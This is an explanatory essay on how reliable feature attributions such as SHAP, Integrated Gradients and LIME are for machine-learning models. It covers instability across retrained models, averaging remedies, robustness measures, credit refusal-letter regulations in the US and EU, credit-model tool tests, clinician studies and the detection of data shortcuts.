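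The paper's numerical predictions need further assumptions. For gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, Caraker and colleagues derive that the leading input of a correlated group looks 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the others, where ρ is the correlation. They assume a formula for the number of splits and that importance is proportional to how often the trees split on an input. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26, but they measured ratios between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth. Lean can confirm that the prediction follows from the assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them. The paper has no such formula for dense networks, and its extension to extremely wide networks is only a conjecture.

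### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each. They counted a pair of inputs as unstable if the two had a correlation above 0.5 and at least three of the 20 models ranked them differently from the majority. At least one pair was unstable in 52 datasets, or 68%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. The survey didn't include any neural networks.

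The 68% counts datasets in which any correlated pair was unstable, however unimportant the two inputs were. It therefore doesn't support the claim in Caraker and colleagues' introduction that the most important input changed in 68% of datasets. They also call the figure a conservative lower bound, because a sample of 20 models will often miss a pair that 10% of all models would reverse. But the opposite error is also likely. A pair that only 5% of models would reverse has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one counting as unstable would be about 90%.

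A separate experiment covers dense networks, but on only one dataset, which has 569 breast tumor samples and 30 measurements of each. This table shows how many of the 435 possible pairs of measurements had a reversal rate above 10%:

| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| 50 XGBoost models | 162 (37%) |
| 20 dense networks | 380 (87%) |
| KernelSHAP's random sample of 50 cases, one dense network | 47 (11%) |
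| KernelSHAP's random sample of 200 cases, one dense network | 18 (4%) |

The last two rows show that KernelSHAP's sampling accounts for only a small part of the 87%. But retraining alone doesn't account for the rest, because each model also had a different split between training and test data. With XGBoost, using the same split for every model reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. The 435 pairs also include many in which neither measurement matters much, so a change in their order would hardly affect an explanation.

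Retraining may be less of a problem with more data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of retraining and sampling on SHAP values for four tabular datasets, using several kinds of models, including dense networks. Retraining generally changed the values more than sampling did on the two small datasets, which had 392 and 988 cases, while sampling changed them more on the two large ones, which had about 45,000 each. For a transformer trained on one of the large datasets, two runs of KernelSHAP with different samples of 100 cases gave different top inputs 42.9% of the time. Larger samples can reduce this instability, but not the differences caused by retraining.

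Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single cases are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones. They assume that averaging over cases doesn't change the gap between two inputs, which isn't always true. Suppose half of all cases are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), with zeros as the reference. A model with weights of 1.01 and 0.99 ranks x₁ first globally, while a model with the weights swapped ranks x₂ first. But in each case, both models rank the same input first.

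### Averaging over many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains many models independently and averages each input's importance over all of them. Inputs whose averages aren't clearly different count as tied. If half the models in the income example have w = 0.9 and half have w = 0.1, both versions of income average 0.5. The lender can keep using its original model, since the others are used only to produce the explanation.

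How many models this takes depends on Δ, the gap between the two inputs' average importance, and σ, how much the difference between them varies from model to model. To keep the chance of getting the order wrong at 5%, the number of models must be at least about

2.71 · σ²/Δ²

If the gap is half as large as the variation, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth as large, 271 are needed.

On artificial data, averaging 25 XGBoost models reduced the reversal rate for correlated pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%. Averaging helped less with the hardest pair in the breast tumor data, two measurements of nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98. Their reversal rate fell from 44.8% with single models to 29.8% with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report a rate of zero for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about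 120 models.

Apart from the extra training required, the main drawback is that the average may not describe the network in use. Suppose the lender's network has w = 0.9 and an applicant's payslip income is wrong. Correcting it changes the output nine times as much as the same correction to the bank-statement income would, but the two variables are tied in the averaged explanation. Caraker and colleagues reply that the discarded ordering is exactly the information that would change with retraining. That is a good reason to discard it when studying which variables matter in general, but an applicant's result comes from one network, and the ordering holds for that network. For debugging a deployed model, they too recommend reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

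A lender could avoid this conflict by basing its decisions on the average of the networks' outputs. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy linearity, so each input's contribution to the averaged output is the average of its contributions to the individual networks' outputs. The explanation is faithful to the model in use and changes less with retraining, but every prediction requires running all the networks. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) likewise explains the combined prediction of several image networks instead of building a consensus from their separate explanations.

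When explanations are averaged over several models, the models need to be trained independently. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) found that explaining one very large boosted-tree model worsened the instability caused by correlated inputs. This is probably because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so an early preference for one of two similar inputs affects all the trees that follow.

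*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) ranks one input above another only if that order holds in every sufficiently accurate model. If the models with w from 0.1 to 0.9 are all accurate enough, neither version of income ranks above the other, but both rank below an input that always contributes 2. This is stricter than averaging, because one model that orders two inputs differently is enough to leave them unranked. The result depends on how much error the user accepts.

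When inputs are near-copies of each other, treating them as a group is simpler and requires only one trained model. At (1, 1), for example, the two versions of income together contribute 1, whatever the value of w.

### Small changes in the input

Even if the network stays the same, two similar inputs can have very different attributions. Researchers usually test for this by changing an input slightly and checking whether the attribution changes while the predicted class doesn't. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this sensitivity as a common problem of attribution methods.

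Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that these tests often count a change in the network's output as a fault in the attribution method. A network's score for a class can change considerably while the predicted class stays the same, and an attribution that explains the score should then change too. Small alterations can even change the predicted class. When the researchers added random noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the network misclassified about half of the altered copies.

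They therefore count an altered input x̃ as similar to the original x only if both the inputs and the outputs are close:

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |F(x̃) − F(x)| ≤ δ

F is the network's raw score for the class it predicted for x, ρ limits the distance between the inputs, and δ limits the difference between their scores. The paper's measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the attribution for x and the attributions for similar inputs, so a lower OSR is better. A separate image generator, trained for each original image, produces the similar inputs.

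Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR, a robustness measure for explanation methods, on convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, small color photos and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one network well and stopped another after one or two passes through the data. On the photos, the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older measure, sensitivity, ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained photo network but fourth for the badly trained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset. The researchers conclude that OSR measures the robustness of the method and not the quality of the network.

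A consistent ranking of methods across networks is weak evidence for this conclusion. OSR, as defined, compares the raw sizes of contributions, so a method that halved all its numbers would appear twice as robust. Methods that produce small numbers could rank well on every network for that reason alone. The experiments also allowed scores to differ by as much as 5, and a drop of 5 in one class's score reduces its odds against each other class by a factor of about 150. The formula given for training the generator also penalizes images until their score has fallen by at least δ, which pushes the outputs apart instead of keeping them close.

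Even identical outputs don't guarantee that the attribution should stay the same. Here are two nearby cases for the example network, on either side of the border where h₁ switches on:

| | (0.55, 0.46) | (0.55, 0.44) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.65, 0.46) | (0.55, −0.44) |
| Integrated Gradients, from zeros | (0.56, −0.45) | (0.55, −0.44) |

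The distance between the two attributions is 1.42 for gradient times input and 0.015 for Integrated Gradients. The gradient should change, because a small increase in x₂ raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. Integrated Gradients hardly changes, and so looks far more robust, because h₁ is inactive along almost all of the line from the reference.

Gradients are unstable partly because of the network itself, so *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tries to make attributions more robust by reducing the curvature of the function that the network learns. Changing only the attribution method can make explanations steadier but less faithful. In tests by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, measured by how well contributions match the changes in output when groups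 of inputs are removed. Stable attributions can also be deceptive, since people can build models that produce misleading ones.

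## Contributions as reasons in lending and medicine

A rejected loan applicant in the United States doesn't receive a list of contributions. The lender's letter gives a few short reasons, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe how lenders get from contributions to reasons. Their study was a joint project with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology. The process has roughly four steps:

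1. Compute how much each input raised the applicant's predicted risk, compared with a reference such as the average applicant or a group of approved ones.
2. Pick the inputs that raised it most.
3. Group related inputs, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late.
4. Match each group to a standard phrase, called a reason code, and print up to four of them.

Fixed rules outside the model, such as refusing anyone with a recorded bankruptcy, can add further reasons. The first two steps are mostly technical, but the last two depend on the lender's judgment and may reduce hundreds of inputs to four phrases.

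### Two accurate letters with different main reasons

US rules leave the choice of reference partly to the lender. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, describes two acceptable methods. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

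Suppose the example network scores loan applications, where x₁ is income and x₂ is the length of the applicant's credit history, both in scaled units. The lender approves scores of 5 or more. If everyone involved is in the region where both hidden units are active, the score is 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, and each shortfall is the slope times the difference from the average:

| | Income | Credit history | Score | Shortfall from income | Shortfall from history |
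|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | | |
| Average of those who just passed | 1.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 0.9 | **1.4** |
| Average of all applicants | 2.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 | **2.1** | 0.4 |

The applicant's main problem is a short credit history when compared with people who just passed, but a low income when compared with all applicants. The choice of attribution method doesn't affect this, because Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP with independent drawing all agree within one linear region. A letter would probably mention both inputs if there were only two, but when there are hundreds, the choice of reference can determine which ones are listed.

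The comparison with people who just passed seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, because it shows what raised similar scores above the threshold. But neither letter shows how to get approved, since the applicant could fix the main reason in either one and still be refused. Lengthening the credit history to 1.6 would raise the score only to 4.2, because h₂ becomes zero once x₂ exceeds x₁. Raising income to 2.2 would give a score of 4.8.

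### What lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can request them. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. According to the CFPB commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason.

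The reasons must, however, "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must also disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The first requirement is an argument against using SHAP with conditioning, since a refusal letter might then name a factor that the lender never scored.

The bureau published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. Blattner and Spiess report that in Circular 2022-03 it reminded lenders that they must "validate the accuracy" of their explanation methods, especially methods that approximate the model. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covers lenders that use artificial intelligence and rely on the bureau's sample forms. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

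The bureau withdrew the circulars along with dozens of other documents in a Federal Register notice (2025), because it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The circulars weren't binding, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. But they no longer have the bureau's published view on how to check that the reasons are accurate, and the bureau has also said it is reducing its enforcement.

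Regulation B changed in 2026, but apparently not in its rules on refusal letters. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect on July 21, none of which concerns these letters. The largest removes the test for lending practices that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects.

According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), starting January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks must also show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors. An applicant can check a list of data without understanding the model, although with 600 entries it would help to know which ones affected the decision.

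The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex mathematical formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

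Contributions don't reliably show the effect of different data, but running the network on that data does.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, significantly affects them. The organization using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing requirements for high-risk systems, which could also affect when applicants can rely on Article 86. The article doesn't require contributions or any particular attribution method.

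### Testing the tools on credit models

Blattner and Spiess tested whether the available tools find the inputs that led to a refusal. They applied tools from several companies, along with open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, to models trained with US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. The models included logistic regression, XGBoost and two neural networks. The networks were probably dense, because the code relied mainly on scikit-learn, whose neural networks are dense. Both had two hidden layers, and the smaller used 44 inputs and the larger 652.

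The cases to explain were 3,000 credit card applicants for whom XGBoost predicted a default risk above 10%, which the study treated as a refusal. Each tool named four drivers, meaning the inputs it considered most responsible for an applicant's refusal. Nobody knew the true drivers, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests:

- **Neighbors:** find another applicant with similar values for the four drivers, and check whether the model would approve that person. If the drivers explain the refusal, it usually shouldn't.
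- **Changes:** move the four drivers in a favorable direction and check whether the model now approves the applicant.

The table gives the averages for logistic regression and for the complex models, which include the larger neural network. "Signed SHAP" ranks inputs by how much they raised the predicted risk.

| Drivers chosen by | Complex: neighbors approved | Complex: approved after changes | Logistic: neighbors approved | Logistic: approved after changes |
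|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP | **4%** | **13%** | **9%** | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | **16%** |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, signed SHAP did far better than random choice, while LIME did only slightly better. On logistic regression, LIME did well in both tests and beat SHAP in the second. This makes sense, since LIME fits a linear model and logistic regression is nearly linear.

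Part of LIME's poor result on complex models may be due to how the tools used it. Two of the three LIME entries ranked inputs by the absolute size of their contributions, so they could list an input that counted in the applicant's favor as a reason for refusal. Two SHAP entries did the same, and the published averages imply that about 19% of their neighbors were approved, compared with 4% for signed SHAP. A lender that ignores the signs could therefore send applicants bad reasons even with a good attribution method.

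The neighbor test can also pass an explanation that names the wrong input. If a network uses x₁ and ignores an exact copy, x₂, then applicants who match on x₂ also match on x₁, so an explanation that names x₂ as the driver passes. The test of changes can catch this error, because changing x₂ alone has no effect. Blattner and Spiess repeated the test of changes, replacing each driver with the input most closely correlated with it. On the complex models, changing the drivers from signed SHAP always lowered the predicted risk more than changing their correlated substitutes did, while for LIME this happened only 56% of the time.

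### Different tools and models, different reasons

Even the better tools often gave different drivers for the same refusal. Pairs of signed SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 out of four drivers on logistic regression, but only 1.8 on the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3, respectively.

Blattner and Spiess argue that most of the disagreement among the better tools disappears when related inputs count as matches, but their numbers don't fully support this. Grouping inputs by what they describe, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, raised the agreement between signed SHAP tools on complex models from 1.8 to 2.25 of four drivers, which removes only about a fifth of the disagreement. Grouping them by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but with only four groups, tools will often agree by chance. The averages for this grouping also can't all be correct, because they imply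 that a SHAP tool and a LIME tool shared 4.3 of their four drivers.

The weaker claim that different drivers often carry related information has better support. The correlation between drivers in the same position on two signed SHAP lists averaged 0.45 on the complex models, compared with 0.17 for random pairs of inputs. A reason given in a letter, such as "late mortgage payments", may therefore be more dependable than the individual inputs behind it.

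Changing the model changed the drivers even more. XGBoost and the larger network predicted defaults about equally well, with scores of 0.871 and 0.860 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the two models shared only 30% of the drivers identified by signed SHAP, or about 1.2 out of four. Reasons can also change when a lender retrains the same network. They can still accurately explain one model's decision, but they aren't a general assessment of the applicant's finances.

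### From a reason to a plan

Blattner and Spiess then asked the companies to find changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. The companies knew which inputs could change in that time and how much they typically changed. The last column gives the share of proposed changes that were larger than any in the data.

| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved | Unrealistically large changes |
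|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Smaller neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

For the larger network, the most successful company got 73% of applicants approved, but its plans changed an average of 538 inputs per applicant, which no applicant could do. The inputs that drove a refusal were also a poor guide to the inputs a plan would change. For this network, a company's lists of the two typically had one input in common, and for 36% of applicants they had none.

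The results probably understate the applicants' prospects. Paying off a credit card improves several inputs at once, such as the average and the maximum share of available credit in use, but many of the tools changed inputs separately. Some applicants were also so far above the 10% limit that no explanation could have brought them below it. Because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide some input names, they could not test the letters that applicants would read.

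### Heatmaps shown to clinicians

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when people use explanations of a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized study in which 457 clinicians assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw the patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, and for some patients also an AI model's predictions.

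Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction, which for biased models could highlight areas unrelated to the disease. The researchers hoped clinicians would notice this and ignore the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change in percentage points:

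| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so a useful benefit remains possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave a loss of about 4.1. About two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to look for bias.

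The models were convolutional networks, and the heatmaps came from GradCAM, which doesn't work on dense networks. An attribution for a dense network trained on patient records would list "age" by name, whereas a heatmap can only highlight bone or soft tissue, so the reader has to guess that the model is responding to age. Naming the variable should make some biases easier to spot. But age is a plausible risk factor for pneumonia, so a clinician who sees a large contribution from it might find the prediction more convincing.

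In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025), Hur, Lee and colleagues asked 63 surgeons and physicians to decide about blood products before surgery, then showed them a model's advice. Some of the advice came with a SHAP chart, the kind of explanation usually given for dense networks. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), participants moved toward the advice by an average of 0.50 when they saw it alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with both the chart and a written clinical explanation.

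The experiment shows that explanations make advice more persuasive and that most clinicians probably need more than a chart, but it doesn't show that their decisions improved. Greater acceptance, like the clarity ratings in the Linear Lens study, is only good if the model is right. The biased models in the JAMA study show what can happen when a model is wrong.

Exact explanations don't necessarily solve this problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices using a linear model. Some participants could see its coefficients, which describe a linear model completely. These participants were better at predicting the model's output, at least when it had only two inputs. But they were worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because the extra numbers distracted them.

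### Three failures with different remedies

These studies involve three kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others:

| Failure | Example | Way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The contributions misstate the computation. | LIME's drivers for complex credit models did little better than random inputs. | Change the inputs and run the model again. |
| The contributions are right but answer another question. | A letter correctly names income, but an average income would still mean refusal. | Ask what decision the reader has to make, and test that. |
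| The reader draws the wrong conclusion. | People who can see a linear model's coefficients overlook its mistakes. | Test readers on cases where the model is wrong. |

A more accurate attribution method helps only when an explanation misstates what the model computed. Even perfectly accurate Shapley values are the wrong tool for a refused applicant who wants a plan for getting approved, and a search over realistic changes would be better. Teaching clinicians to read attribution charts would not help if the charts were wrong.

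It isn't always clear which failure has occurred. In the JAMA study, the clinicians may have misread accurate heatmaps. But the heatmaps may also not have shown them whether to trust the prediction for a particular patient. A heatmap marks the regions that influenced a prediction, but not which features of those regions mattered, so highlighted bone could reflect the patient's age or the exposure of the X-ray. To find out which happened, researchers could tell some participants in words what the model relies on. If those participants then ignored the biased predictions, the problem would lie in the heatmaps.

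### Finding shortcuts and faulty data

Contributions have a better record when developers use them to look for faults. A developer can check a strange contribution against the data, so it doesn't have to be exact or give the full reason for a decision.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks and found that they performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The attributions suggested a reason, since they highlighted not only the lungs but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

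This could happen because the training X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 came from different sources, so a network could do well by recognizing the source. The failure at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the heatmaps suggested what it might be. DeGrave and colleagues also used a second kind of network to alter images until the prediction changed, and they tested suspicious features by editing them by hand to see whether the output changed.

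These networks were also convolutional (DenseNets), but the procedure works for dense networks too, because one can compute the contributions of their inputs and then test suspicious inputs by changing them. In a table of patient records, the code of the hospital or the machine might play the same role as a marker on an X-ray. Such a shortcut may be easier to find because it has its own column, unless the network detects the hospital from a combination of ordinary measurements.

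Some faults come from what the data represent. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate model, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate, readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers decided against using the neural network because they couldn't tell whether it had learned the same pattern, or others like it.

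A negative contribution for asthma would have been a useful warning, even if its size was only approximate. It would also have been faithful, since asthma predicted survival in the data. The danger was concluding that patients with asthma needed less care. A clinician who knew how hospitals treated these patients could see the problem, but the attribution could not have explained it.

Contributions can also reveal errors that appear after a model is put into use. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees*, used SHAP to divide a model's prediction error, instead of its output, among the inputs. Their model predicted how long operations would take at a hospital. As a test, they swapped the codes of two operating rooms partway through the data. The total error hardly changed, so ordinary monitoring would have missed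 the swap. But the input for one of the rooms, which had been reducing the error, began to increase it. Charts of these contributions also exposed a real, temporary fault in the hospital's records.

That model consisted of decision trees, for which exact SHAP values are fast to compute. With a dense network, the developer would have to estimate them, but an average over thousands of operations doesn't require an accurate value for each one. The hospital also learns how long each operation took and can check the model against that, which a refused applicant can't do.
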